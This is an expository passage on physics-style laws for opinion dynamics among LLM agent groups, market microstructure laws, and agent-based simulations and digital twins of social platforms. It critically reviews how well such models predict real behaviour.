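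Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the others' choices and states which option it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps, no reward and no instruction to agree. The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

They write *m* for the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. The probability that an agent chooses the first option approximately follows

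P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose 75 of 100 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.5. With β = 1.5, the next agent chooses that option 82% of the time, and the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8, the agent chooses it 69% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. A large group stops drifting when the share of supporters equals the probability of choosing that option, which gives

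*m* = tanh(β*m*).

For β = 0.8, the only solution is *m* = 0, an even split. For β = 1.5, an even split is still a solution, but the slightest majority grows until *m* is near 0.86 or −0.86, with about 93% of agents on one side. The behaviour changes at β = 1. Physicists use the same equation for a ferromagnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others and heat disturbs this alignment.

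Full agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option at its next turn. The expected number of dissenters in a group of *N* is therefore about *N*e^(−2β), which falls below one when β is above ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely.

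| Model | Largest group likely to agree | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 | More than 3.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The evidence at that size is limited. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement among 1,000 agents was measured in a single run.

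Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a single measured number is enough to predict" how a whole group will behave. This is true only for a group of a given size, because β changes with size. A developer who measured β with 50 agents could not safely use the same number for 500. De Marzo also told Dolan that every model followed the law, but the preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

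### Groups with preferences and a history

The options also had to be meaningless. When the choices were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, dealt with this by adding a bias, *h*, so that the equation becomes

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

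If β is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1, meaning the agents slightly prefer the first option, the equation has two stable solutions. In one, 95% of agents support the first option, and in the other, 88% support the second. Which one a group reaches depends on where it started. If *h* is above about 0.14, only the solution favouring the first option is stable.

The researchers fitted β and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions by measuring how often an agent chose each opinion under different splits among the other agents. They then started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against. The equation correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would switch to the other opinion. This is better evidence than a good fit, because measurements of single choices predicted the later behaviour of whole groups.

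Two groups with identical members can also hold opposite opinions because of their histories, a property physicists call *hysteresis*. An analyst who knew both parameters perfectly would still need to know how the group began.

In large groups, agents that see everyone's choices find it harder to agree, but agents that meet in pairs can become more predictable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs in the naming game. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations and to derive an equation for infinitely large ones.

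With GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups of three agents settled on the favoured word 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, groups of 100 did so 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always did. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word. The equation explains one of these cases, because full agreement on either word is unstable. However, the equation requires a complete table of how the model responds, so it does not remove the need to know how the individual model behaves.

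### Agents on a network

Real agents rarely see a list of everyone's opinions. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated over 10,000 communities in which agents exchanged short messages only with their neighbours in a network. Most communities had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise, and either answered a two-option mathematics question or said whether it agreed with a political statement. Agents received messages from friendly and unfriendly connections in separate inboxes.

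The law they fitted gives the probability that an agent chooses the first answer in the next round:

P = σ(*aF* + *bU* + *g*).

*F* is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions, where the first answer counts as 1 and the second as −1, and *U* is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours. The agent's own leaning, *g*, is calculated from a numerical summary of its persona and the question. The function σ turns the total into a probability. El and colleagues fitted *a*, *b* and the formula for *g* to observed changes of opinion, separately for each model.

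The researchers compared the law with three simpler forecasts. The first assumes that no agent changes its opinion, the second uses only each agent's own leaning, and the third adds a pull towards the community's average opinion. Agents seldom change their opinions, so a forecast of no change would score well on ordinary accuracy. The researchers therefore used a score that gives equal weight to agents that switched and agents that stayed, and to both answers, and on which random guessing gets 50%.

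The table shows forecasts for GPT-4o mini on political statements, with all eight rounds predicted from the starting opinions alone. The law had been fitted only on random networks, and the fitting used none of the test networks.

| Test network | No change | Own leaning only | Pull towards average | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.0% | 48.9% | 57.2% | 77.2% |
| Low-rank social network | 57.0% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 89.3% |
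| Square grid | 65.2% | 46.8% | 61.7% | 83.5% |
| Triangular grid | 57.4% | 47.4% | 62.4% | 73.2% |

These large improvements show that who talks to whom matters. The advantage was often smaller on mathematics questions. For Gemma 3n on new random networks, the law scored 68.4% and the pull towards the average scored 68.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 60.8% and 60.5%. The law was clearly better for both models when the forecast covered only the next round.

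The older models in the main experiment might have been unusually easy to predict, so El and colleagues also tested communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eight-round forecasts on new questions scored 70.4% for political statements and 67.4% for mathematics.

El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended differently, so no law of this kind could predict every community's outcome. They therefore also compared the predicted and actual shares of communities with each outcome, such as staying split or switching majorities. The predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The law overestimated how often individual agents kept changing their answers, but these errors mostly cancelled out in the totals.

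### Markets with traders that choose at random

Individual behaviour mattered even less in an experiment from economics. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. In an auction where buyers and sellers could make offers at any time, these programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did. This efficiency came mostly from the auction's rules and the ban on losses.

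The gains from trade are a weak test, though. If a buyer values a book at $50 and the seller values it at $30, a sale at any price in between creates a gain of $20. A law that predicts this total would not show whether the price was competitive or set by a cartel. Cliff and Bruten (1997) later showed that random traders' prices can stay far from the competitive level when supply and demand are lopsided.

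*The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tested a similar idea on 11 stocks. Its model assumes that traders place and cancel orders at random, at rates measured on the London Stock Exchange. The model explained 96% of the differences between stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the differences in how fast prices wandered. But it takes the rates of orders and cancellations as given, so it would not have predicted that buyers would withdraw on 6 May 2010.

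The *square-root law* of price impact relates the size of a large order to how far it moves the price on average:

price change ≈ *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*).

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, σ is the typical daily price movement and *Y* is a constant close to 1. If a stock typically moves 2% in a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large moves the price by only twice as much.

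In *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Belong to the Strict Universal Scalings?* (2024), Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the law with eight years of data covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent was one half, within the margin of error, for both individual stocks and individual traders. In *The "Double" Square-Root Law* (2025), Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues scrambled the traders' identities in Tokyo data and built artificial large orders from the result. The artificial orders followed the same law, which suggests that the law comes from how the market absorbs orders rather than from what particular traders know.

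### What the averages leave out

The flash crash shows that a law can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a single event. If we assume a typical daily movement of 2%, the square-root law predicts that the fund's order, at 1.5% of the day's volume, would lower prices by about 0.24%. Prices actually fell by 5 to 6%. The law may still be correct about large orders in general, but regulators worry mainly about exceptions like this one.

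Laws of this kind are also of little use for attribution. The majority-force equation treats all agents as interchangeable, so it cannot identify the agent whose choice tipped an evenly split group. The scrambled Tokyo orders followed the square-root law because the law does not depend on who traded. The regularities in comments and upvotes on Moltbook have the same limitation.

The laws also don't explain why a parameter has its value. El and colleagues found that friendly neighbours with the right answer to a mathematics question had more influence than those with the wrong one. Perhaps correct answers came with more convincing reasons, but the law has no term for what the messages said, so it can't be used to test this. In De Marzo and colleagues' preprint, models that scored higher on a general knowledge test could usually agree in larger groups. This is a pattern across a few models,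 and it doesn't explain how training produces it.

The most practical problem is that the components change. A provider may replace a model within months, whereas air molecules behave as they did in the seventeenth century. The versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in the majority-force study date from April and May 2024, and the estimated limit fell from about 1,000 agents for the first to about 80 for the second. A customer who upgraded would have had to measure the majority force again. People can also change their behaviour, as the Lucas critique warns. For example, traders who know a reliable law of price impact will split up their orders to take advantage of it.

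### Whether a law without a mechanism gives understanding

Many people would say that an equation fitted to agents' choices doesn't explain them. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, and moving the needle would not prevent the storm. Similarly, the equation could be accurate without containing any reason for the choices. The same equation also describes magnets, which supports this view, since whatever makes a language model conform is presumably not what aligns atoms in iron.

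Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a simple model can explain a pattern when we know why the details it omits make no difference. If networks with different designs and training all follow one curve, a full account of any one network would include much that is irrelevant to why its group agreed. On this view, someone who knows that the majority force is above the threshold understands the agreement better than someone who has read every agent's output.

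Both sides can accept a test from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), that an explanation should show how the outcome would change if something else changed. The barometer fails this test, but the equation with a bias has partly passed it, because it predicted which groups would keep an opinion when researchers changed how the groups started. El and colleagues suggest deliberately changing networks, messages and starting opinions, but leave this for later work.

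Rule 146 needs no such experiment, because the law for its blocks follows from the rule for its cells. Anyone who works through that derivation can predict and explain the blocks. But the derivation requires knowing the rule, and the hope was to manage without knowing the rules. Boyle published his gas law in 1662, long before physicists had an accepted molecular explanation for it, and engineers made good use of it in the meantime.

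A company with 500 agents could test how reliable its own law is. It could instruct the agents to give less weight to each other's choices, then measure the new majority force by showing individual agents made-up lists of opinions. Finally, it could check whether the whole group stops agreeing when the equation predicts it will.

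## Agent-based simulation and digital twins

A company that has no reliable rule for predicting how its agents will behave together can still build a copy of the system and run it. An *agent-based simulation* is a computer model that runs many interacting decision-makers and records their combined behaviour. If the real system is computationally irreducible, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do.

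### How to build one

Suppose a marketplace wants to know whether prices would fall if it limited sellers to one price change a week. Its analysts first write the components, which are a pricing rule for each seller and a rule for how customers choose. They then add the couplings, so that customers respond to the listed prices, their purchases determine each seller's sales, and each seller's software uses those sales to set its next price.

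Some numbers in these rules are unknown, such as how many customers leave when a price rises by $1. *Calibration* means choosing these numbers so that the simulation reproduces records of the real market, such as last year's average price. Because customers arrive at random, no two runs are the same, so the analysts run the simulation many times. Finally, they change only the repricing rule, run the simulation again and compare the results.

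The comparison is more precise if each run with the new rule uses the same random numbers, and therefore the same customers, as a run with the old one. Suppose the average price varies between runs with a standard deviation of $10, and paired runs have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between two paired runs then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 10² × (1 − 0.9)), or $4.47, compared with $14.14 for unrelated runs, so the analysts need only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. They lose this advantage if the market is chaotic, because even a small change soon makes the paired runs unrelated.

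A general model could be enough for this marketplace. Such a model represents a kind of system, such as any market with a few learning sellers. A *digital twin* represents one particular system, and its operators calibrate it to that system's data and keep it up to date. A twin of Amazon's book market would need the actual sellers, their rules and their current prices. Researchers often use "digital twin" more loosely.

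### Facebook's bots

*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, Facebook's simulation of its own social network. WW's bots sent each other friend requests and messages through Facebook's real back-end code, part of an infrastructure of hundreds of millions of lines, whereas most simulations use a simplified model of the platform. Privacy restrictions kept the bots away from real users.

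A layer of software called the "mechanism" controlled what each bot could see and do. Engineers could test a new privacy restriction by changing this layer, without touching the platform's code. To study scams, they trained one bot by rewarding it for finding suitable targets, while other bots acted as targets by following fixed rules. They could then look for mechanism settings that made it harder for the scammer bot to find targets.

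Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", using the real platform, from "end user realism", how closely bots behave like people. A bot can expose a software bug without behaving like a person. As many as 25% of Facebook's most serious bugs came from interactions between users. But forecasting how people would respond to a new restriction requires bots that behave realistically, and running them on the real code does not make them do so. The real code also makes runs harder to repeat, because Facebook's engineers keep changing it.

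The clearest public evidence of later use comes from software testing. In *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) reported that automated tests found 115% more faults on average when the simulated users' accounts had built up a history, as real accounts do. Over 21,000 engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, had used such accounts for manual testing in a system called Test Universe. The two papers share three authors, but Test Universe is not necessarily a version of WW. Finding more faults also doesn't show that the bots could predict how people would react to a new policy.

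### A short-video platform in four parts

In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from four modules, which they call twins.

| Twin | What it stores | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | Traits, tastes and memories | Chooses each user's actions |
| Content | Topics, lengths and view counts | Creates videos and updates their records |
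| Interaction | Settings for a single viewing | Determines watch time, likes, shares and comments |
| Platform | Logs and current policies | Ranks and promotes videos, and tracks trends |

When a user receives a video, the Interaction twin first checks whether the video's opening is strong enough to stop the user from swiping away. If so, the twin scores how well the video matches the user's tastes, adds random noise to get a watch time, and randomly determines whether the user likes, shares or comments.

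The twins communicate through an event system. When someone watches a video, the system records a "video watched" event in a permanent log and passes it to the modules that need it. Each module can change only its own data, so a researcher can trace any change through the log.

Each policy is a replaceable part of the Platform twin, so researchers can test a different one while leaving everything else the same. One promotion policy shows each new video to about 100 people, shows the successful ones to about 500, and then promotes the best of those more widely. Language models do only a few jobs, such as planning creators' posts and predicting trends, and the twin switches to simple rules if the budget runs out.

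The first experiment used 48 runs to compare plans written by GPT-4 with a fixed template. Creators' total revenue from viewers' gifts averaged 5,690 per run with GPT-4 and 5,491 with the template, a difference of 3.6%. If each average covers 24 runs, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment had 27 runs and compared three ways of managing trends.

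| | No intervention | Simple rules | Rules using GPT-4's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average watch time (seconds) | 9.66 | 9.67 | 9.79 |
| Concentration of views (Gini) | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.964 |
| Diversity of hashtags (bits) | 4.469 | 4.469 | 4.469 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's forecasts increased engagement without narrowing the range of topics. But the diversity figure is identical to three decimal places under all three policies, even though views became much more concentrated. The figure probably measures which topics creators upload, not which topics people watch.

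The program also has a technical problem in how it models the simulated users' tastes. After a user finishes a cooking video, the program moves the user's list of preferences towards that video's features. But it predicts whether the user will like the next video by comparing those preferences with a different list, which it generates at random from that video's keywords and creator. Two cooking videos with slightly different keywords get unrelated lists, so whether a user enjoys one is almost unrelated to whether they enjoy the other.

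Despite its name, the simulation is a general model, and neither experiment compares its results with data from a real platform. The simulated creators' incomes are very unequal, as real ones are, but the simulation starts by assigning creators activity levels from an unequal distribution.

### Training the users and the policy

In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put more work into simulating users by training a language model on the posts and actions of real Twitter users. The model predicted what a user would do, such as post or retweet, with 65.6% accuracy, only 5 points higher than the same model without this training (60.6%). Random guessing scored 36.1%. They also report that the simulated population's average opinion on anti-abortion legislation followed the "expected" course after a series of news events, which is a much weaker test than a comparison with opinion polls.

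Zhang and colleagues' simulation compares policies a researcher has chosen, whereas PolicySim learns a policy by trial and error on its simulated users. One learned policy raised the share of interactions between users with opposing views from 4% to 56%. Another reduced the spread of a false claim from 40% to 24%.

This kind of search makes errors in the simulation more dangerous. The algorithm searches for policies that score well with the simulated users, including ones that work only because those users are unrealistic. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their policies in the same simulation, so their test could not detect such policies.

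### Thirty months of a forum

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) compared their simulation with real data much more carefully. They simulated a technology forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, in 30 runs of 30 days each. They set the forum's size, turnover and posting rates using ten real 30-day periods, then compared the runs with a separate set of 30 periods.

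| Average per 30 days | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Share of connected users in the network's core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |

The 99% confidence intervals for the simulated and real forums overlapped for the numbers of users and opening posts. This test is lenient because the real forum varied so much that its interval for users ran from 505 to 677. These numbers also depend largely on rates set during calibration. The simulation had no equivalent of the real forum's small group of very active users.

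Average toxicity was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat, an error of about 20%. Two opposite errors partly cancelled out in the simulated average. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones. A moderator who used the simulation to decide where to intervene would therefore focus too much on opening posts.

### Telegram during a war

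In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested a simulation on an event larger than anything in its calibration data. They collected 1.07 million messages from public Telegram channels covering conflicts in the Middle East. Using only messages from March to May 2025, they built 100 agents, each based on one real channel. They then simulated June to August, which included the war between Iran and Israel that began on 13 June.

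The agents were not told about the war, but they could learn of it from each other and from 20 official and state-media channels, whose real messages the simulation replayed. Their language model, Qwen2.5-72B, was released in 2024, before the war, so its training data could not have covered it.

For comparison, Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran two simpler simulations that reused old posts. In one, channels posted at their usual rates. In the other, their rates rose with the square root of the number of official messages.

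| | Language-model agents | Rates that follow official messages | Usual rates | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages, relative to real | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Correlation with real daily messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Increase in these messages on 13 June | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | None | 10.6 times |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
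| Overlap with real forwarding links | 22% | 43% | 43% | 100% |

The language-model agents followed the course of the war best, which is good evidence because the researchers had not fitted the model to those months. But the agents greatly underestimated the first day, wrote about the conflict too often, and forwarded messages from the wrong channels. The results for these agents come from a single run.

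### Adding news to a feed

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked the effect of an intervention rather than past behaviour. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news. Agents took 0.03 actions on news per feed without an intervention, 0.23 with two news posts added, and 1.62 with those posts also moved to the first and third positions.

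Only the effect of adding news could be compared with an experiment on people, a study of YouTube by Yu and colleagues. In that study, news rose by 16.3 percentage points as a share of what people watched. In the simulation, news rose as a share of the agents' actions by 6.6 points when the researchers added two posts and by 11.0 points when they added four. Because the interventions differed in size, Li and colleagues divided each effect by the increase in news as a share of the feed, which gave 1.36 for YouTube, and 1.33 and 1.11 for the simulation.

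These ratios are close, but agents that chose posts at random would have had a ratio of 1, since their actions would match whatever was in the feed. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

The large effect of position has no such comparison and may partly be an artefact. People scroll through a feed, whereas the model receives all 40 posts in one prompt, and language models tend to treat text differently depending on where it appears in a long prompt. Without any intervention, 70% of the agents' actions were on the first three posts. The feeds also did not adapt to the agents' actions, so the experiment left out the feedback loops of a real platform.

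### Why matching the past is weak evidence

*Equifinality* means that different rules can lead to the same outcome. All three Telegram simulations came within 12% of the real number of messages, including the one that ignored the war. An analyst who checked only this total would have chosen the rule based on official messages over the language-model agents.

The problem is worse when the analyst wants to test a new policy. Suppose 30% of the clicks on a platform go to news. In one model, 30% of users always choose news and the rest never do. In another, everyone clicks the first post, and the platform puts news first in 30% of feeds. Both models reproduce the past figure exactly. If the platform starts putting news first in every feed, the first model predicts that the share will stay at 30% and the second predicts 100%.

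Matching more patterns helps because fewer candidate rules can reproduce them all. In this example, records of which position each user clicked would distinguish between the rules. But a new policy can still take a system outside the range of its calibration data. The busiest day in the Telegram calibration period had 2.5 times the usual number of messages about the conflict, which gave the researchers little information about a day with ten times the usual number.

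A better test is to forecast the effect of a change before seeing the result. Li and colleagues recommend doing this with an experiment on people. A company could also calibrate its simulation to data from before a past policy change, then check whether the simulation predicts what happened afterwards.

### The trouble with language-model users

Language models have made simulated users much more flexible, but agents that run on the same model tend to be too similar. In one simulation of Telegram, different channels' posts were about 40 times more similar in meaning, by one measure, than those of real channels. A method that perfectly identified a planted propaganda campaign among real channels did little better than chance in the simulation, partly because ordinary simulated channels already looked coordinated.

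Too little variation can also change what a population does. In an example based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each of 100 users shares a rumour once a certain number of others have shared it. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first user shares it unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone shares it. If every threshold is 50, which barely changes the average, nobody shares it.

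Agents are also hard to calibrate through instructions. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis made small changes to their prompt's wording, the share of forwarded messages ranged from 2% to 24%, compared with about 10% on Telegram. They eventually set the rate in ordinary code and let the model choose only which messages to forward.

The Voat agents had no memory of their own, which may be why they returned to the same conversation partners less often than real users. Tomašević and colleagues used a model without the usual safety training, because standard models produce text too polite for a hostile forum. Some critics consider this kind of simulation circular, since a model trained on hostile discussions may repeat them. The researchers accept that the toxicity came from the model and its instructions, and claim only to study where it appears.

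### Does growing a phenomenon explain it?

Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, wrote in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (1999): "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He claims that growing a pattern in a simulation is necessary to explain it, but that a successful simulation is only a candidate explanation. People sometimes misread him as saying that growing the pattern is enough. Equifinality is a good reason for Epstein's caution, because the two models of news clicks both produce the same 30% and at most one of them can be right.

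Even the claim that growing is necessary is too strong if "growing" means running a simulation, because the two sellers' multipliers explain the price of the fly book without one.

Another objection is that a faithful simulation is as opaque as the system it copies. If a simulated market crashes, the analyst still has to explain why the simulation crashed. Language-model agents make this worse. Epstein had in mind agents with simple rules that anyone could read, but the Telegram agents run on a model with 72 billion parameters, and nobody can read those parameters to find a rule for posting about a war.

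However, researchers can rerun a simulation and change one thing at a time. When their agents reacted weakly to the war, Antonakaki and Ioannidis suspected that the agents already wrote about the conflict too much on ordinary days, because half of the example posts in their prompts were about it. They matched the examples to each channel's real mix of topics, an experiment nobody could run on the real channels, and the increase on 13 June grew from 2.2 times to 3.0 times. The old examples therefore seem to explain part of the weak reaction, although each version ran only once.

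An experiment like this explains the simulation, but it explains the real system only if the real components would respond to the change in the same way. An investigator could rerun a simulated flash crash a thousand times with and without Navinder Sarao's orders and get a clear answer about his responsibility. But that answer would depend on the modeller's guess about how other firms' programs reacted to his orders. A marketplace that runs its sellers' pricing software can put the actual programs into the simulation, so it has to guess only how customers will behave.
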